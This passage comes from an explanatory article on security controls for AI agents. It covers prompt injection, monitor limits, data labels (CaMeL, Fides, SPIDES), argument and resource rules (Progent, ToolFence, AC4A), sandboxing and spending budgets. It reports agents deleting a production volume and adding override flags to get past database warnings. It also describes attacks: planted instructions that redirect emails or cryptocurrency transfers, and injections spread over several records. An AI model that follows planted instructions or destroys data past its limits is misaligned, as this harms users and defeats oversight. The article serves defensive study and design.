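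Dropped tables have already been a problem for one Railway customer. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's science education business asks Railway for the kind of help that PocketOS received. Railway replies that the cases are very different because the PocketOS agent deleted a volume, and Railway's safeguard exists for events at that level.

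Madden blames the database tools more than the agents. Older tools stopped at a warning, but the error message included the option that overrides it, so an agent trying to finish a task would add the option. Prisma 8 has no command for wiping a database and needs no shadow database. A tool for updating development databases stops when a change would destroy data and lists the affected tables and columns, and the user's approval covers only that list. Each migration records which version of the schema it expects and will not run on a database at any other version. This would probably have prevented the July 2026 loss, though Madden is describing Prisma's own product and gives no figures on how often agents still lose data with it.

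Expiry rules are easy to overlook. Many storage services can automatically delete files that reach an age the customer sets. An agent asked to cut storage costs might lower that age from seven years to thirty days, and the service would then delete the older files without receiving a delete request. A firm should treat a change to this setting as a deletion and require approval for it.

Restoring data also takes time, and most of the harm to PocketOS's customers came while they waited. A firm can measure its readiness by how long a restoration takes and how old the restored data is. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the most neglected capability in the work it covered, and found no study that set targets for either measure.

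A firm cannot keep everything either. Thirty full daily copies of a one-terabyte database take up thirty terabytes, although many systems save space by storing only the changes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also lets people, in certain circumstances, have a firm erase their personal data without undue delay. A recovery window of a few days is easier to defend than keeping deleted data indefinitely. A firm that restores an old backup must also repeat any erasures made since that backup, or the deleted customer data will reappear. Deletion is harder when agents have a memory, because a summary or search index may still contain what the original record held. *Always-On Agents* found that researchers had barely begun to work out how to verify deletion from agent memory.

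## Blocking the release of data

A control on the release of data has to work before the data leaves, because a release cannot be undone the way a deletion can be undone from backups. Revoking the agent's credential after a release only stops further reading and sending. As Zhou and Zhang point out, it does nothing about information that a recipient already holds.

Release is also harder to recognise. A deletion is often a single call that a check can refuse, whereas a release usually takes two calls, and the task may need both, as Alice's summary does. They do harm only if the wrong records end up in the email or the email goes to the wrong person. Removing `send_email` from the list also leaves other routes open. A web search sends its query to the search company, a calendar invitation can carry data in its description, and a hosted service that summarises a document receives a copy of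 it.

### Prompt injection

An agent can release data by accident. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can misread a request or make an unnecessary tool call even when all its data is trustworthy. An attacker can also cause a release deliberately through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes.

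Prompt injection works because a model receives one body of text that contains both its user's request and the material it has looked up. A customer could, for instance, write an instruction in a web form that the firm stores in March's records, and the assistant may treat that instruction as part of its task.

Teaching the model to ignore every instruction it reads would make it much less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise a GitLab issue, finds that the issue depends on another, and sensibly summarises both. A tool's documentation also consists of instructions. A helpful instruction differs from an attack in who wrote it and how far it changes the task, and the wording alone may not show either.

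*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on browser agents, reports that adaptive attackers have repeatedly got past both the training and the filters that developers use against injection. Many researchers therefore now assume that some injections will succeed, and use conventional software to limit what those injections can do.

### What a monitor can enforce

There is a mathematical limit on how well software that checks an agent's calls against an allowlist can keep data secret. Such software is a monitor, a program that watches another program's steps and stops it before a step that would break a rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors.

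A monitor observes only one run of a program, and only the steps taken so far. Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation occurs at some point in the run after which no later step could make the run acceptable. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Access control is one, because a program violates it as soon as it attempts a forbidden operation.

A safety property can also cover a combination of calls. Schneider's example is a rule against sending anything after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state where it permits everything, and after the first file read it moves to a second state where it refuses every send. This rule would keep March's records inside the firm, but it would also make Alice's summary impossible.

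The firm wants a looser rule that lets the assistant email Alice after reading the payroll file, provided she learns nothing about payroll from the email. Schneider showed that no monitor can enforce exactly this rule. Suppose the assistant reads the file and then emails Alice to offer a meeting at ten. The email contains no payroll data. But if Alice knows the assistant would have offered eleven had the file listed a certain colleague as dismissed, she can infer that it did not. Nobody can detect this leak from that run alone, because it depends on what the assistant would have sent if the file had been different.

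*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) made the distinction precise by treating a system as the set of all runs it can produce. A system obeys the rule against sending after reading if each of its runs does, so a monitor can check the runs one at a time. Secrecy, however, is a property of the whole set. One classic definition, noninterference, requires that for every run, the system also has a run with no secret inputs and the same publicly visible events. An observer who sees only the public events then cannot tell which of the two runs took place.

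Forbidding more runs can never break a rule that applies to each run separately, but it can break secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, where nothing determines which of the three it outputs. An observer who sees a 1 learns nothing, since a 1 was possible whatever the secret was. If someone restricts the system to the runs in which it outputs the secret bit, every output reveals the secret.

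A list of permitted calls is a rule that can be checked by looking at a single run. It can stop the assistant from reading the payroll file or from emailing Alice, but if it allows both, it cannot guarantee that the email reveals nothing about the file. Adding more prohibitions does not necessarily help. Schneider noted that a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees secrecy, but it will then refuse some harmless runs. In practice, the available methods are approximate, so some refuse harmless messages and others let small leaks through.

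*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, corrected problems in Schneider's earlier account of what monitors can enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separated the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Agents take both kinds of action. The host program can usually only observe a web search that runs on the model provider's machines, so a rule in that program cannot stop the query from carrying data out.

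### Limiting where data goes and what the agent reads

The simplest approximation is a list of approved destinations, such as the trusted repositories and domains that coding agents already use. An office assistant writes to different people every day, so a fixed list would either block legitimate messages or allow too many recipients. It makes more sense to limit each message to the recipients the employee names in the request. If an employee asks the agent to email Alice, the agent may send that message only to her.

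Zhou and Zhang distinguish looking up a permitted recipient from adding a new one. If an employee has chosen Alice as a recipient, the assistant may get her address from the company directory. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would go beyond what the employee permitted, and a document cannot authorize that.

The limit also has to hold until the email is sent. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a system correctly records that a summary may go to Alice, but then obtains a credential that permits sending mail to anyone. The mail service can check that credential properly and still deliver the summary to Bob. Either the credential has to include the recipient, or something has to check the recipient before the request reaches the mail service.

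Even a correct list of permitted destinations can let data reach the wrong person, because many websites and shared services have thousands of users. A rule that names only the site allows an agent to post a public comment there as well as save a private note.

An agent cannot release data it has never read, so the firm could also narrow the grant further, from March's records to the fields that the summary needs. Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems that work this way. AirGapAgent limits the private data supplied to a conversation, and IsolateGPT keeps the data of connected apps separate.

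How much an agent reads depends on its plan. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan that processes approved records locally with one that fetches a broader set and sends it to a hosted analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, even though the task doesn't require the extra access. A firm that trims permissions only after the agent has chosen its plan would miss this unneeded access. Some reading is unavoidable, however. Alice's summary requires March's records, and once the assistant has read them, something still has to control where they go.

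### Following a labelled record

Labels let a rule depend on the data as well as the call. A label typically records who may read the data and whether an outsider could have written it. Software outside the model copies the label to anything made from that data and checks the label before a call sends the result anywhere. Suppose the records for March are labeled "staff only", and one of them contains the customer's planted instruction. The employee asks for a summary to be sent to Alice, who is not on the staff.

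**CaMeL**, from Google DeepMind, splits the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The first model, the planner, sees the employee's request but not the records. It writes a short program that reads March's records, has them summarised, and emails the summary to Alice. An interpreter, which is conventional software, then runs the program.

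When `read_record` returns the entries, the interpreter tags them with their sources and permitted readers. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary, and the summary inherits both tags. The planted instruction reaches this second model and may distort the summary, but it cannot add another email because the planner has already written the program.

Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter calls a policy, a small function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a policy can, for instance, block sending anything derived from private data to someone not entitled to read it. Under that policy, the interpreter blocks the email even though the employee asked for it. The email can be sent only after somebody with authority over March's records makes Alice a permitted reader.

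Like ToolFence, CaMeL can check where an address came from. A policy can reject an address that the second model extracted from the records, because an attacker could have planted it there.

**Fides**, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which one model chooses each tool call after the previous one returns. The conversation has a label that starts as trusted and public. March's records arrive with a stricter label, so Fides stores them in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model passes that name to an isolated second model, which puts a summary in another variable. The first model then requests `send_email` with Alice's address and the second variable as the body. Fides inserts the summary when the call runs.

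Fides has two policies that restrict the release of data. The first requires that untrusted text did not influence the decision to send a message or the choice of recipient, though the message body may contain such text. The second requires that every recipient be permitted to read the message's contents.

A firm that enforces only the first policy lets the summary go to Alice. She is not a permitted reader, but the employee's request determined that she should get it, and nothing in the records influenced that. Security researchers call this robust declassification, which means that a user may lift the secrecy of some data but an attacker cannot influence the decision. If the firm enforces both policies, someone must first add Alice to the permitted readers. The first policy alone suits documents that the employee is free to share. Payroll files need both, because an employee who wants to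 send one may not have the right to.

Sometimes the model needs to see what is in a variable, for example when the employee wants the email sent only if sales fell in March. The model can inspect the variable, but Fides then gives the whole conversation the stricter label, and the first policy blocks the email. To avoid this, the isolated model can give just a yes-or-no answer. A policy may accept that answer even though it came from untrusted text, because one bit cannot hold an instruction.

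Zhou and Zhang object that a one-bit answer can still permit too much. If the question is whether a draft is approved for outside release, a "yes" sends out the entire draft. Restricting the format limits what an attacker can express, but the firm still needs a rule about whose "yes" to accept.

### Labels on web pages

Both systems rely on tools with a known effect, such as sending an email, but a browser agent works through clicks and keystrokes. It may also read data from different sources on a single page, such as a shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's saved card number.

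Zverev and colleagues' SPIDES system relies on website operators to label the elements of their pages. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust, and SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted. It hides untrusted and confidential elements behind variables, much as Fides does.

The actions SPIDES allows then depend on the site. On a trusted site the user may be logged in, so a click or a form submission could spend money or change an account. SPIDES allows these actions only if no untrusted text has influenced them. Clicking on an untrusted site, or filling in a form on any site without submitting it, can send data but cannot use the user's account. SPIDES allows these actions if no untrusted text has influenced them or if the data's label permits the site to receive it. Anything else needs the user's approval, except for tools that run arbitrary code, which SPIDES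 always blocks.

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which limits how code from one website can interact with another. Zverev and colleagues argue that enforcing a similar separation on agents would be the wrong goal. Ordinary tasks involve copying data between sites, such as collecting laptop specifications from several shops into a note-taking app. A leak can also happen within one site, such as when private account details end up in a public comment.

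### Attack success and task completion

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They paired each task with every attacker's goal from the same environment, 36 goals in all. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, an unprotected agent carried out the attacker's goal 152 times. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21. After the policies were added, AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that none was a real injection.

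They also measured how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Same agent with label policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with label policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Policies alone made the agent much less useful outside travel. Hiding data from the model recovered part of the loss, because text it has not read does not taint its later calls. Some of the remaining failures are deliberate, since many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies exist to prevent. Others happened because GPT-4o confused variable names. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised Fides's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so current ones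 would probably do better.

The evidence on CaMeL is more mixed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Nikolaou and colleagues reran AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49, failed at 22, and blocked 26 even though they were legitimate. A stronger planner would probably fail at fewer tasks, but the number blocked depends more on how strict the policies are.

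Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to systems in which one agent delegates work to other agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately. They set no policies on data, so the experiment tested how well CaMeL protects the plan but not the reader tags.

To test SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. The test is unusually severe because they let the attacker choose the model's output whenever the model read text that an attacker could have written. Across five recent models, no attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, which asks for approval when data crosses from one site to another. With SPIDES, the models completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks.

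A firm should not expect zero successful attacks on its own system. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a firm can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Zverev and colleagues assumed that users can always tell a safe approval request from an unsafe one. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and real users approve nearly every prompt in Claude Code, so they may approve some requests that they should refuse.

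### How labels fail

When an agent combines two documents, the result inherits the labels of both, so only people entitled to read both may read it. If Ann, Ben and Chloe can read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev can read the other, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of the two. An assistant that inspects many documents in one conversation may end up able to send almost nothing to anyone. Starting a new conversation for each task avoids this, but the assistant then loses what it had learned. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, which finds the earlier messages that matter to an answer and generates the answer again from those alone, so that it inherits fewer labels.

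A wrong label is more dangerous than a strict one, because every check still passes. SPIDES treats an unlabelled element on a trusted site as trusted and public. If the operator forgets to label a salary field, the agent can send the salary to any site without asking anyone. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although the sender may have shared it more widely. A label can also become wrong later. Zhou and Zhang warn that a tool may start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same.

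Labels can also be too coarse. SPIDES records permitted readers as whole websites. If the assistant used webmail in a browser, a label could allow the mail site to receive March's records, but it could not allow Alice to receive them while excluding Bob.

They can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, including planted text, into its instruction to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole instruction as its user's request and also sent the applicants' data to an outside address. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, passes data between agents through a separate channel that the receiving planner cannot read. It reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero, but the agents completed fewer tasks.

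Even perfect labels would not stop Alice from learning something from the time of a meeting. Fides controls the direct copying of data, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can see which calls an agent makes may still infer a little from them. Preventing this would mean refusing almost every call an outsider could observe once the agent has read something confidential. That is close to Schneider's rule against sending after reading, and it would again leave Alice without her summary.

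## How a rule is checked before an action runs

Deny rules, lists of approved recipients and data labels all take effect between an agent's request for an operation and the operation itself. As a function, the decision at that point is:

d = D(t, a, s, P)

Here t is the tool, a its arguments, s the current state, and P the policy, or the rules in force. The result d is allow, ask or deny. The state covers anything else the rules depend on, such as which file a name currently refers to, how many payments the task has already made, and whether someone has withdrawn the grant. The agent's reasons for making the call are not an input, so a model misled by a prompt injection cannot change the result by justifying the call.

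### One check, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to clear out its old drafts, and the assistant requests `delete_file` with the argument `drafts/summary`. The firm's policy allows the assistant to delete files it created that day, requires approval before it deletes anything older, and forbids it from deleting backups.

The host program first intercepts the call, which works only if every route to the file passes through it. It then reads the arguments and refuses the call if any are missing or malformed, because guessing a value could make the operation act on the wrong file.

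Next, the check has to find the object that the path actually refers to. `drafts` may be a shortcut to the shared drive, where `summary` is a colleague's only copy of a report. A rule that matched only the text `drafts/summary` would treat that report as one of the assistant's own drafts. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, ZTAC, that identifies the real target before the decision and checks again during use that the operation reaches that target. The second check is needed because another program could redirect the shortcut in between.

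The host program can now check the call against the rules. The file is old and belongs to a colleague, so the rule for older files applies and the result is "ask". The prompt should show the employee the file's real location, because the shortcut's name would make the deletion look harmless. If the employee agrees, the host program must run exactly the call it checked. If the employee refuses, the host program reports the refusal to the agent, which can carry on with the other drafts.

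### Rules about arguments

A rule can name a tool and also set conditions on its arguments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a list of such rules. One might allow `send_email` when the recipient is Alice, and another might forbid `delete_file` when the path contains "backup". Progent checks each call against the rules for that tool, starting with the forbid rules. It permits the call if no forbid rule matches and at least one allow rule does, and it blocks all other calls by default. When it blocks a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user to decide, or return an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

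Fixed values are only useful if they are known when the rule is written. If a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, nobody can put the recipient in a rule until the agent has opened the bill. Progent handles this by changing the policy during the task. A language model proposes new rules as results come in, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether the new policy would permit any call that the old one did not. If it would, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. In one example, the agent learns that its user's Slack name is "alice". Limiting Slack messages to that name needs no approval because it narrows the policy, but adding the right to send email expands the policy and so needs approval.

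In ToolFence, from Li and colleagues, a rule can specify where a value must come from. In their example of a tool called `send_money(recipient, amount)`, the permission has the effect label "financial", requires both arguments to match the exact values in the user's request, and covers one payment. A permission can also require a value to come from a particular source, such as a field in the bill, or let the agent choose an argument that doesn't affect authority.

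The effect labels include reading, communication, writing to outside systems and deletion. They come from a list of reviewed tools that the host program controls, so a payment cannot be labeled as a read based on the tool's own description. Reads do not use up a permission's budget, so a payment mislabeled as a read would not count against it.

ToolFence allows a call only if four conditions hold together:

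StageOK ∧ ToolEffectOK ∧ BindOK ∧ (free uses > 0)

An action may run only if the task has reached the right stage, the tool and its effect match the permission, each sensitive argument has the right value or origin, and the permission has at least one use left. The argument check stops planted text from redirecting a payment whose tool and amount are both correct.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent. In both tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the policy to imitate a careless user, so the solver did not affect these results. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no AgentDojo attack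 succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, which suggests that reviewing them would take little work.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete rules, and that hostile text in a tool's result could cause an update to loosen those rules. The solver flags updates that loosen the rules, but this addresses the second objection only if someone reviews them and rejects the bad ones. The first objection applies to any system of this kind, because the software enforces a rule even when the rule is wrong.

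Checking tool names alone is not enough. The best evidence is a test in which Li and colleagues removed one part of ToolFence at a time, using Llama 3.3 70B and attacks from ASB. Without the checks on sensitive arguments, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, while the share of tasks completed under attack hardly changed. Removing the ability to add permissions during a task left attack success about the same but cut task completion from 44.3% to 35.8%.

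Li and colleagues also measured how many unauthorized calls got through as they made the rules stricter. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule that named only the tool accepted 89% of them. Adding the origin of the arguments reduced this to 85%, adding the stage of the task to 45%, and adding a budget to 6%, without refusing any legitimate call. The size of each reduction mostly reflects their choice of calls, because they had added many that came at the wrong stage or repeated a finished action. The small effect of checking origins therefore doesn't contradict the earlier test.

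All the unauthorized calls that still got through came from a single task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. An origin check cannot block these calls because the account details come from the user. Both systems rely on the user's request being honest and on attackers being unable to alter the checking software. ToolFence also relies on its list of tools and effects being correct.

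Attacks that unfold over many steps remain a serious weakness for ToolFence. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, 29.4% succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3% with no defence. Some attackers spread their instructions over several records until a harmful step looked necessary for the job, and the model that reviews missing permissions approved it. The checks are fairly quick. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL.

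Neither system fully controls what a permitted message contains. Progent's example rule for Slack fixes the recipient but accepts any text, so data labels are still needed to keep payroll figures out of a message to that recipient.

### Rules about resources

If an agent can reach the same calendar through two tools and a web page, rules about arguments have to cover each route separately. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches the permission to the calendar itself. A permission consists of a resource and an action, such as "June 2026" and "read". Resources form a tree, so permission to read a year includes every month and day in it.

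For ordinary tools, the application supplies a function that takes a call and its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call if nothing remains. Suppose the agent asks for events in June and July but may read only June. The permission for July remains, so AC4A refuses the call and shows the user the missing permission.

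For web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to the same resources and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box over every listed part the agent doesn't have permission for. An agent with permission to read June's events can see them, but the button for saving a new event stays covered.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this on a tic-tac-toe site and on a flight booking that involved Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. In the booking, AC4A blocked the agent from reading the July calendar, adding an event, booking the flight and reading the credit card until the user granted each permission. They triggered some of the forbidden requests on purpose and did not report how often attacks succeeded or tasks were completed. The demonstration shows that one set of permissions can govern both routes, but not how often the mappings go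 wrong on other sites.

AC4A does not check whether those mappings are correct. If a calendar's function lists only January for a call that returns events until mid-February, the agent sees two weeks of events that nobody approved. On the web, AC4A works like a denylist, because any part of a page that the configuration file does not mention stays visible. A site redesign could therefore expose private data until someone updates the file.

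The three systems would treat the same requests differently:

| Request | Progent | ToolFence | AC4A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an account named in planted text | Blocks it if a rule fixes the recipient | Blocks it, unless the user's request also names the account | Blocks it only if the application treats each payee as a separate resource |
| Repeat a payment that has gone through | Allows it unless the policy has changed since | Blocks it once the budget is spent | Allows it until the user removes the permission |
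| Pay any amount under $200 | A rule can compare the amount with the limit | Usually fixes the exact amount instead | Hard to express |
| Read a calendar page in a browser | Has no rules for clicks on a page | Needs a tool with named arguments | Applies the calendar permission to the page |

### Why the text of a command is not enough

Even a rule about resources may depend on an operation's name. In Sharma and Grossman's sample code for the tic-tac-toe game, a call counts as writing only if its name contains "delete", so an operation called `clear_history` would count as reading. The developer could correct that by listing the site's few operations and their effects, but nobody can list all the effects of `run_command`, because its argument can start any program on the machine.

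Suppose the firm allows the assistant to run a project's tests. The command is always the same, but it runs whatever the test files contain, and the assistant may have just edited them. The same command can therefore be harmless on one run and delete a folder on the next. In the decision function, t and a are unchanged and only s differs.

Reading the test files as well would help, but no checker can determine the effects of every program from its text. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will delete a file. Given any program that runs a calculation and then deletes a file, it could also determine whether the calculation ever finishes, because the deletion happens only if it does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. A checker can still classify many programs correctly and block those it can't classify, but it would then block a lot of useful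 work.

Command allowlists in shipped products have also had flaws in which the checker parsed a command differently from the system that ran it.

### Confining programs and web requests

A system can limit what a program can reach instead of predicting what it will do. When a running program tries to open a file, the operating system can identify the file and refuse access. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to Model Context Protocol servers, the code behind an agent's tools. These servers often run with all the rights of the person who started the agent.

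In AgentBound, each server comes with a manifest, a list of the general abilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves specific folders and internet hosts. AgentBound runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that holds only those folders, with a firewall that blocks every other host. If the firm confined `run_command` to the project folder this way, an edited test could not open the payroll records or send them anywhere. It could still damage the project, because the prototype makes a folder either read-only or fully writable, and a program that can write to a folder can usually delete files there.

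Bühler and colleagues ran servers with known attacks inside AgentBound. The firewall blocked a maps server that secretly switched to a different internet address. AgentBound did not stop an attack from a clock server, whose description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a separate tool, because both the tool and the address it used were permitted. A check on the origin of the recipient, like ToolFence's, is meant for such cases, so a firm needs both kinds of control. AgentBound added a few tenths of a second to a server's startup and less than a thousandth of a second to each later operation.

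The manifests are harder to get right. The researchers had language models draft them for 296 popular servers and asked the developers of 96 servers to review theirs. They report an accuracy of 80.9%, but this represents 17 of the 21 developers who gave a verdict, and most never replied. The researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand, and 28 of the models' drafts matched these exactly. Most of the mistakes in the other drafts were missing abilities, which would break a function of the server without letting it do anything harmful.

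For a browser agent, the equivalent of a file access is a request from the browser to a website. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent forbidden to open a certain site directly could still reach it through a search engine. The paper's system, also called ceLLMate, checks every web request rather than the agent's clicks. It relies on the site's operator to publish a map that labels each important request with its meaning, such as "view cart" or "place order". A policy can then allow an action, deny it or attach a condition, such as a $50 limit.

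Checking that condition requires the current order total, which Amazon shows on the checkout page but doesn't include in the request that places the order. ceLLMate therefore reads the total from the page and stores it. If the agent increased the quantity and ordered before the page had updated, the check would use the old total. To prevent this, ceLLMate slows the agent down so that each action takes effect before the next one starts.

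Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate on GitLab with a policy that let the agent read and write issues. To imitate an agent that an attacker controlled completely, they wrote 12 scripts that tried to delete projects, steal access tokens or add a collaborator. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Pages took 7% to 15% longer to load, depending on the size of the map. Every script needed an action that the policy forbade, so the test didn't cover the harm an agent could do with permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to comment on an issue could still put a secret in the comment.

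ceLLMate's reach also depends on its maps. The researchers made GitLab's by hand, with 51 entries, and an action missing from the map gets no extra protection. Nor does ceLLMate check WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates.

### When a precise rule becomes a general credential

A check can follow its rule correctly and still permit too much if the rule has lost some of its detail on the way, as when an employee's approval to send a summary, S, to Alice turns into a credential for sending mail to anyone. Zhou and Zhang give a condition that a faithful implementation has to meet:

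α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

The credentials and software rules that put a policy into practice must allow only effects that the policy permits. This requirement can be written as α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧, where P is the approved policy and M(P) stands for those credentials and rules. E(M(P)) is the set of effects they allow, whether or not the agent ever causes them. α translates these effects from technical terms, such as a delivery to a certain mailbox, into the terms of the policy. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits, and ⊆ means that every item in the first set is also in the second.

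The only effect the employee's policy permits is that S goes to Alice. The general mail credential can also be used to send S to Bob or the payroll file to Alice. α translates the first of these into "S goes to Bob", which is not in ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails. The condition fails even if the assistant only ever writes to Alice, so testing the assistant on ordinary tasks would probably not reveal the problem.

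Few mail services are likely to offer a credential limited to S and Alice, so the host program will usually have to hold a general credential and do the checking itself. The assistant must not be able to obtain that credential, or a program it starts with `run_command` could send mail without the check. An implementation can be stricter than the policy and still meet the condition, but it will block some legitimate work.

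Zhou and Zhang give three requirements for software to verify the condition in advance. First, the policy and the tool descriptions must use a logical language simple enough for a program to settle every question in it. Second, α, which estimates what a call does, may overestimate but must never underestimate. For example, a calendar function underestimates if it reports only January when the call also returns February's events. Third, the agent must be confined so that it has no way around the checks. AC4A's function for calendar calls and ceLLMate's map of web requests each do part of what α does, and AgentBound helps with confinement.

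Zhou and Zhang suggest making such checks easier by giving each tool an "effect contract" that states what it can read, send and change. They have not tested the idea. A contract that omitted an effect would cause the same kind of error as a faulty calendar function.

### Two agents and one purchase

Some limits cover a whole task, so checking each call or each agent separately is not enough. Suppose an employee lets the assistant buy one laptop, and the assistant delegates the search to two sub-agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but the firm ends up with two laptops. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, the policy permits each purchase as a single effect, but not the history that contains both.

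One solution is to reserve the item before buying it. The system keeps one shared record for the task, containing the limit (L), the number of items already bought (u), and the number reserved for orders in progress (h). It accepts a new order only if u + h < L, and then immediately adds one to h.

| Event | Separate limits | Shared record with L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A asks to buy | A has bought nothing, so the check allows it | u + h = 0, so the system reserves the item for A |
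| Agent B asks to buy | B has bought nothing, so the check allows it | u + h = 1, so the system refuses |
| The orders go through | Two laptops | One laptop |

The test and the reservation must happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise both agents could read u + h = 0 before either had reserved anything. ToolFence's budget combines the two in this way and keeps separate counts of free and reserved uses.

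A single agent can also exceed a spending limit by placing several orders. Meng and colleagues point out that a rule allowing any order under $50 would accept two orders of $49. ceLLMate can count the orders and block any after the first, but it keeps the count in the browser, so two agents in separate browsers would probably each get their own count.

Failed connections make the count harder to keep. If agent A places the order and the shop does not respond, the order may or may not have gone through. ToolFence keeps the use reserved until it has a confirmed result, and frees it only if it can verify that the order did not go through. Many services also accept an identifier for each order so that they can recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. This works well for ordinary software, which repeats the same request, but Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may react to a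 timeout by changing the order or switching to another tool. If it tries a different shop, that shop has no record of the identifier. The shared reservation still prevents a second purchase there, because no free use is left.

If the employee withdraws permission while it is unclear whether the first order went through, the agent can no longer retry, but the order may still be processed. Somebody has to ask the shop, and until it answers, the system should count the laptop as bought, even though this delays the replacement if the order never went through.

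## Who writes the rules and who approves exceptions

A check outside the model enforces whatever policy it receives, even a bad one. An administrator or the user can write that policy, or a model can derive it from the task. An administrator knows which systems are live and which records the law protects, but has to write the rules before knowing the task. The user knows the task but may not know what each tool can do. A model can write a new policy for every request within seconds, but it may misread the request, and planted text may mislead it.

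Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and role-based access controls may reach sensitive data that nobody meant it to have. Under role-based control, an administrator attaches rights to a role, such as "sales assistant", and assigns the role to an agent. The role has to cover everything a sales assistant might need, so it nearly always grants more rights than one task requires. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that hand-written policies quickly become inadequate because agents change their plans as they learn new facts. It also cites another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, psychological acceptability. People tend to switch off security that gets in their way, so the paper recommends that software write much of the policy.

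An administrator's rules are still useful as an outer limit that neither users nor agents can loosen. The files an agent works on shouldn't be able to loosen it either. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file cannot switch Claude Code into auto mode or the mode that bypasses permissions, so a stranger can't use that file to turn on either mode for a programmer who downloads the project.

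### How Conseca and MiniScope derive permissions

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation, and any context the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names. It does not receive the text of emails, because an attacker could have written it. For each operation, the model returns whether the agent may use it, a pattern the arguments must match, and a reason in plain English. Conventional software then checks every call against the policy and gives the agent the reason for any refusal.

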